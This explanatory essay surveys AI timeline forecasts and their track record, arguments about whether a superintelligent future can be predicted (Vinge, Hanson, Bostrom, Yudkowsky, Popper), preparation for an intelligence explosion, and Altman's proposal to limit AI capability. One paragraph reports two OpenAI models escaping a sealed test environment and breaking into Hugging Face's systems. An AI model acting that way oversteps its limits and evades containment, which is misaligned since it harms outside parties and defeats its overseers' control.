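The panel also estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to a change comparable to electricity, 24 percent to one comparable to farming, and 11 percent to one comparable to the rise of humans. The last category comes closest to the Singularity, which Kurzweil dates to 2045.

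The best-known forecasts of a much faster change come from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The authors called this the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. They have since changed their minds in both directions:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the full automation of coding back by three to five years compared with their earlier model.
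- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved it forward again. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates slightly closer. Kokotajlo then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.
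- In November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from these figures that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model. Their new methods mostly put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

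These dates depend heavily on the 80 percent guess. If AI caused only half of the acceleration METR measured, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.45, not 1.7. Several of the methods also assume that a recent trend at one company will continue in a straight line, which would be wrong if the remaining work is harder to automate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

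| What AI has to do | Who made the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the bet's Turing test | Metaculus users, October 2025 | 85% before 2030 |
| Replace AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Outperform most professionals at non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 80% before 2100, and if so, a median of 2050 |
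| Do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, October 2023 | Even odds by 2047 |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, October 2023 | Even odds by 2116 |

The choice of test doesn't explain all the differences. The expert panel's test leaves out physical work, so it should be easier than doing every task, yet the panel gave a later date than the researchers did in 2023. This may be partly because the panel's question also requires most of its members to agree that AGI exists. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report, so it may give earlier dates in its next forecasts. Kurzweil's 2029, once an extreme forecast, now lies between the AI Futures Project's dates and those of the surveys.

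### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

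The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. In August 2026, three months before Alpöge announced the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

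The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75 percent in July. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

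Epoch AI examined a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Most expected AI to advance quickly, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
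| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate. The two groups may disagree mainly about how much the tests matter, so someone can correctly predict next year's test scores and still be wrong about when AI will replace workers. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly predicted no large changes in GDP or employment by now.

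The recent errors are a good reason to move forecasts of slow progress to earlier dates for work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming. They are weaker evidence about jobs that depend on judgement or physical skill, where AI has had fewer surprising successes. It is also unclear how far ahead good forecasters can predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, about a 2022 tournament, explains that the questions to be settled in 2030 will help show whether people who predict well in the short run also do so over longer periods.

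## Can anything be predicted about a world with superintelligence?

Most forecasts of AI stop at the date when it surpasses human intelligence, and Vinge thought nobody could foresee what comes after that point. Nobody can test his claim directly until superintelligence exists, but people can examine the reasoning behind it. Several critics did so in a 1998 debate with him, and later writers have worked out more precisely which predictions the reasoning rules out.

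### Why a superior mind might be unpredictable

Vinge first met the problem as a writer. He wanted to follow his early story "Bookworm, Run!" with a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. In a recollection reprinted in LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, he says that he never wrote it, and that when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can give a character unlimited time to think, but can't invent a plan beyond the author's own ability.

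The same reasoning can be applied to the whole future:

1. To predict an agent's choices in detail, you must be at least as good at making those choices as the agent is.
2. Superintelligent agents will be better than people at the choices that matter most.
3. So people cannot predict those choices in detail.
4. The choices of superintelligent agents will largely shape the future.
5. So people cannot predict the details of that future.

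In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof shows only that people can't predict every decision a more intelligent machine makes. Such a machine can still make many choices that anyone would guess. If a chess program can take its opponent's queen for nothing, a beginner will usually expect it to do so. Yampolskiy allows for this by claiming only that people can't predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that they may do better than chance.

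The first premise is also true only of predictions that arrive in time to be useful. Someone asked on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* page whether a person could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by doing all its calculations on paper. In principle they could, without being good at chess. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need over a thousand years to predict a move that took it three minutes.

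With these corrections, the argument is strong against anyone who claims to know exactly how a superintelligence would win a war or cure a disease. But it doesn't support Vinge's broader claim that the future is "unknowable", because none of the five steps rules out more general predictions.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky's best-known example, from *Belief in Intelligence* on Read the Sequences, is also about chess. He imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves, and would guess the same next move for either. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still lets him predict that Kasparov will probably win.

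An observer may be able to predict that a program will win without being able to predict its moves. Suppose the observer has an even chance of guessing each move. The chance of guessing all 40 of the program's moves in a game is then about one in a trillion. But if the program's Elo rating is 800 points above its opponent's, the observer can expect it to score 99 percent of the points.

LessWrong makes the same contrast with a player that moves at random. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5 percent chance. You would give the same odds for a player choosing among them at random, but you expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. A strange move by the random player is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue probably means that the program found something you missed. The odds you give single moves don't determine who you expect to win, because you can't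 calculate where every sequence of moves leads.

Yudkowsky compares predicting what a superintelligence will do to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will reach the airport. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city. A passenger who didn't know where the driver wanted to go could predict very little, however skilled the driver was.

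So the chess case shows that people can know something about a more intelligent agent. It is less useful for predicting what an actual superintelligence would do, because people may not know its goals. It doesn't help at all when two superintelligent agents want incompatible things, just as a beginner watching two equally strong chess programs can't predict the moves or the winner.

Chess is also a closed world with fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A perfect noughts and crosses program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. If the program could get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, that strategy would no longer guarantee a draw.

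*Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that in 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the open internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. People running such a test can know what counts as success and still misjudge which actions are possible.

In the real world, people may fail to recognise a good plan. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physical facts that make it work.

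### The 1998 debate about Vinge's wall

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and then anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

Most of these critics accepted that machines would reach the human level, which Vinge was used to hearing people deny. They objected to his claim that no one could know what would follow. Vinge often supported this claim by comparing people with goldfish or other animals, so the critics examined those comparisons closely.

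Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can use abstract thought and language to describe almost anything, including minds unlike their own. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson therefore expected our view of the future to fade gradually into a "fog of possibilities", as it usually does, rather than stop at a wall.

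The programmer Hal Finney responded to the comparison between people facing a superintelligence and insects facing people. An insect probably doesn't understand anything, so its failure to understand people is unsurprising. Finney thought the fair question was whether whatever an insect has in place of understanding works on people. It often does. A butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals also helps it escape from people, and lice and cockroaches have thrived in human company for thousands of years. By analogy, people might correctly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything those minds think.

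Finney's point is good but not very comforting. A butterfly's instincts protect it from a child with a net, but not from a developer who builds over the meadow. Insects also acquired their instincts over many generations in which the unlucky ones died, while people would have to predict what superintelligence will do without that kind of practice.

In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He defended the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Over the previous five or ten years, he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one, but have extraordinarily good intuition because of the processing beneath it. People could imagine such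 a mind by extending their own experience.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, agreed with most thoughtful people that it is very hard to imagine what our descendants might become in a billion years. But Vinge expected changes as great as that within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson asked for an argument that change would come so fast. In reply, Vinge mainly repeated his comparison of human thought with natural selection. Hanson eventually concluded that Vinge's concept meant little more than that big changes would follow once superhuman minds exist.

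Nick Bostrom objected to making unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity. He pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it means that people not only know nothing about the world afterwards but can't learn anything about it. If that were true, nobody would have reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could tell which actions would help.

### What people might still predict

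Physics is the safest basis for prediction. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the debate, argued that a prediction can be useful without being certain, as long as it identifies some futures as more likely than others. Physical laws can at least rule out a few. If no signal can travel faster than light, a superintelligent machine that sends a question to another four light years away would wait at least eight years for a reply. People may also find new limits using known physics. In 1982 physicists proved, using only facts known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

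Chaos limits what a superintelligence could predict. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces (5^12 is about 244 million). A machine that measured the ball's position a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces.

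These limits help us little in predicting what people will do. We can know that a perpetual motion machine is impossible without knowing which machines people will build. Nielsen admitted that we can infer hardly anything about politics or society from such constraints. Yampolskiy also cites a reason to doubt that we know all the relevant laws, which is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what their descendants would discover by the twentieth, even though both were equally human.

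Bostrom's boldest prediction, which drew on both physics and motives, was that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had suggested that the sky looks empty because civilisations past their own Singularity are too strange for us to interact with. If Bostrom is right, such a civilisation would be hard to miss, so probably none has arisen nearby. But the sky could equally look empty because his prediction is wrong, and nobody yet knows which explanation is correct.

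Economics supports another group of predictions. Bostrom argued that if many independent agents compete, some of their behaviour should follow from ordinary economic rationality, whatever they think about. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) predicts some of the harm such competition could do. If caution slows growth, the most reckless companies and countries will grow fastest, and more careful ones may lower their standards to keep up. Competition may also lead people to hand over one task after another to AI systems that do the work better, until humans have little influence left.

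Such predictions require competition to last. It would end if one system or government gained control of everything, which Bostrom thought quite likely. Rivals who can't trust each other today might also use AI to negotiate a slowdown. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that share their clients' secrets with each other, report only the agreement they reach, and forget everything else. Even if competition continues, economists can predict that companies will try to cut costs, but not what they will make.

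The most informative predictions would come from knowing a superintelligence's goals. Bostrom reasoned that a being with very advanced technology could make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly where the world would end up. In his track hypothesis, each plausible set of values leads to its own final state, and once events are on one of these tracks, they continue to the end. For example, a superintelligence that valued only park benches would fill the universe with them, though Bostrom couldn't think why anyone would build such a superintelligence.

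Bostrom himself noted that it might be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter best satisfies a given value, and that people might be unable to imagine what life in such a world would feel like. A third problem has grown since 1998. Bostrom assumed that, barring a serious mistake, a superintelligence would have the values its makers chose. But developers train neural networks instead of writing their goals, so they can't be sure what a system would do in a situation they never tested.

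A superintelligence can't be certain of its successors' behaviour either. According to Arbital, an agent that designs a more intelligent one has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. If each generation makes even a small error in passing on its goals, the errors could add up over a rapid series of generations and make the first system's goals a poor guide to the last system's.

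People can predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal, because many goals require the same means. An example on LessWrong is a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could see that it moves energy efficiently, and infer that someone intelligent designed it, without knowing what it was for. Yampolskiy expects all sufficiently intelligent agents to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. It is therefore reasonable to expect a superintelligence to seek energy and computing power, but we can't tell from this how much it would take, or whether it would leave enough for people.

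Finally, people can make parts of the future more predictable by deciding them in advance. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both have a reason to sign while neither knows who will win, because a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources is worth more to them than a 20 percent chance of everything. If the value of resources grows with their square root, and having everything is worth 1, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2.

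But once one side has won, it no longer gains anything by keeping its promise. So the agreement supports a prediction only if it includes some way to bind the winner, such as safeguards built into the AI systems.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that the future is unpredictable long before Vinge wrote about the Singularity, and for a reason that doesn't involve superior minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned as follows:

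1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise is the important one. To predict a discovery in full, you would have to know its content, and then you would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. Asked what a wheel is, the person describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and so invents it.

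Popper's argument applies whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. He held that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. By this argument, a superintelligence could not know in advance everything it would discover, because it would then have nothing left to discover.

Popper's argument rules out less than its conclusion suggests. People can often predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution, just as they can predict the winner of a chess game without knowing the moves. Popper also accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under given conditions. He rejected the belief that history follows laws we could use to predict its whole future course. Kurzweil's curves, which attach dates to future progress, come close to that belief, though they predict the price of computing without specifying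 which inventions will lower it.

If Popper is right, superintelligence adds less unpredictability than Vinge thought. The world of 2125 would be largely unforeseeable even if people made all the discoveries at their usual pace. If AI compressed a century of discoveries into ten years, the world ten years ahead would be just as hard to foresee. This supports Hanson's view that the real dispute is about timing. Superintelligence would add a new kind of unpredictability only if humans could not understand some of its discoveries even after someone explained them.

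### Is Kurzweil's optimism consistent?

Kurzweil says that it is difficult to see past the Singularity, and also that life afterwards will probably be much better. These claims are compatible because he calls foresight difficult, not impossible. A doctor can find it hard to predict the course of an illness and still have reason to expect the patient to recover. Kurzweil likewise needs a reason to expect that life will improve.

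Kurzweil thinks some predictions are possible, mainly because he expects the new intelligence to continue human civilisation. In an exchange with More published in 2002, he objected to the phrase "the remaining human future". He wanted to call the time after the Singularity "post biological" instead of "post human", and thought it would still be "infused with (our better) human values".

This makes Kurzweil's position consistent, but it isn't strong evidence for a good outcome. Human civilisation has produced slavery and world wars as well as medicine, so a future that continues it could be terrible. Training on human writing connects language models to human culture, but that writing contains people's worst ideas as well as their best. Kurzweil seems to have seen the difficulty, because he immediately added, "At least that is what we need to strive for," which turns his prediction about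 values into a goal.

If the future were unforeseeable, nobody could be confident about whether it would be good or bad. Yudkowsky overlooked this in his contribution to the 1998 debate. He thought questions about life after the Singularity rested on assumptions that would no longer hold, and he said he couldn't model it. Yet he also wrote that it would be good, because superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is good. He has since become one of the best-known pessimists, and in 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares.

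His pessimism is more consistent than his early optimism was, because he no longer relies on the future being unknowable. He argues, as he does about Kasparov, that people will lose if a superintelligence's goals conflict with human survival, even if nobody can say how. The weak point of this argument is that it depends on a prediction about the machine's goals.

The chance of disaster depends on how well developers succeed in building systems that avoid unsafe ways of reaching their goals, not just on how many such ways exist. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. A pessimist might conclude that if people know nothing about which way a machine will choose, they should expect an unsafe one. But this assumes that every way is about equally likely, and developers are trying to make the unsafe ones less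 likely.

### Preparing for what nobody can foresee

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that much of the future is unforeseeable and ask what people should do now. They think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their list of the resulting problems includes new weapons, seizures of power and the rights of digital minds. They say the list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined yet, which may be most of the new technologies.

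To illustrate a century of progress in a decade, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier.

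People would not speed up along with technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest imagining that the last century's technology arrived at its normal pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This argument for preparing requires only that inventions come much faster than people and institutions can respond, not that anyone knows which inventions will come.

An obvious objection is that people should leave these problems to superintelligence. If it turns out to be dangerous, no other preparation will matter, and if it is safe, it will solve the problems better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. They think there is little point in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which will probably come late. But they give several reasons to start early on other problems:

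- Some dangers could arrive before a safe superintelligence does. A group could use less advanced AI to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence that came later.
- Some choices are easier now. Countries are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and changing them later may be hard.
- Some measures take years however good the advice is, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing a leader before the end of a term.

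For problems that nobody has thought of, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend improving decisions in general. Governments could give officials who handle sensitive work access to the best AI systems, and train those officials before a crisis. AI systems that make forecasts could build a record on questions with clear answers, so that people would know how far to trust them on harder ones. Governments and companies could also agree now on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, because a series of modest steps might otherwise never seem urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI does half of the work of machine learning researchers.

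The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, shows the value and limits of preparing like this. A general rule can cover unforeseen inventions of a familiar kind, but not a kind that nobody has imagined. The drafters knew nothing of nerve agents, which German chemists discovered in the 1930s, or of genetic engineering, but the treaty covered weapons based on either because it banned broad categories instead of listing specific weapons. It did not cover nuclear weapons, which nobody in 1925 was planning for. Some signatories also broke it.

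Deciding early is also risky, because people who know less about the future are more likely to choose badly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that early choices may be hard to reverse. This favours measures that keep options open. They suggest, for example, a temporary agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the solar system, which would leave time to decide how to govern it.

In 1998 Vinge recommended dealing with uncertain forecasts by writing several scenarios and asking what early signs would distinguish them. He expected that if engineers kept designing software in the traditional way, large systems would keep failing and the Singularity would not come, but he thought it probably would if they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. Neural networks,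 which often surprise their makers, became practical in the 2010s, so the sign he was looking for appeared roughly when he guessed it would.

### Altman's proposal to keep AI within sight

In December 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called on governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about ..." (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He added that people may find it harder to control what they can't understand. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well, and wanted limits on how fast and how far it could proceed.

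His tone had changed since July, when Fortune (2026) reported his claim that the singularity had already arrived. Riemer and Peter quote him as expecting it then to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". By December he said that people were only on the eve of it. He said the need for limits was hard for a "natural-born tech accelerationist" to accept, but that he cared more about people staying in control. His predictions still included an end to the common cold and a much better quality of life.

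The proposal follows from the argument about superior minds. If people can't predict an agent because it is much more capable than they are, an agent closer to their level should be easier to predict. Yampolskiy suggests a similar rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence.

A limit on how far AI may surpass humans would be hard to write into law, because the gap differs from one ability to another. AI can already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but it still does badly at much open-ended research. A limit on a system's best ability would ban systems that exist today, while a limit on its average ability might allow one that was superhuman at designing weapons. Regulators would probably have to set a separate limit for each dangerous ability.

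A limit on intelligence would also leave other sources of surprise. Millions of systems no more intelligent than a good scientist could make discoveries faster than anyone could follow, so Altman is right to want a limit on speed as well. Yudkowsky notes that a machine can be less capable than people overall and still surprise them, if it looks for solutions where they don't. And by Popper's argument, people could not foresee their own future discoveries even if they banned AI. At most, a limit could keep the future about as hard to predict as it has been so far.

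Competition makes any limit harder to keep. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that rules slowing AI down would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries without such rules would gain an advantage. Altman's company, OpenAI, still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could follow both plans if the researcher worked within the limit, but the researcher is meant to speed up the progress that the limit would restrain.

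Altman doesn't think the limit has to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter, which would let AI advance further without widening the gap. Kurzweil also expects people to keep up by extending their own minds, but he wants human and artificial intelligence to grow together, whereas Altman would hold AI back until people get smarter. How long that would take depends on how quickly people can improve themselves, and so far AI has been improving much faster.
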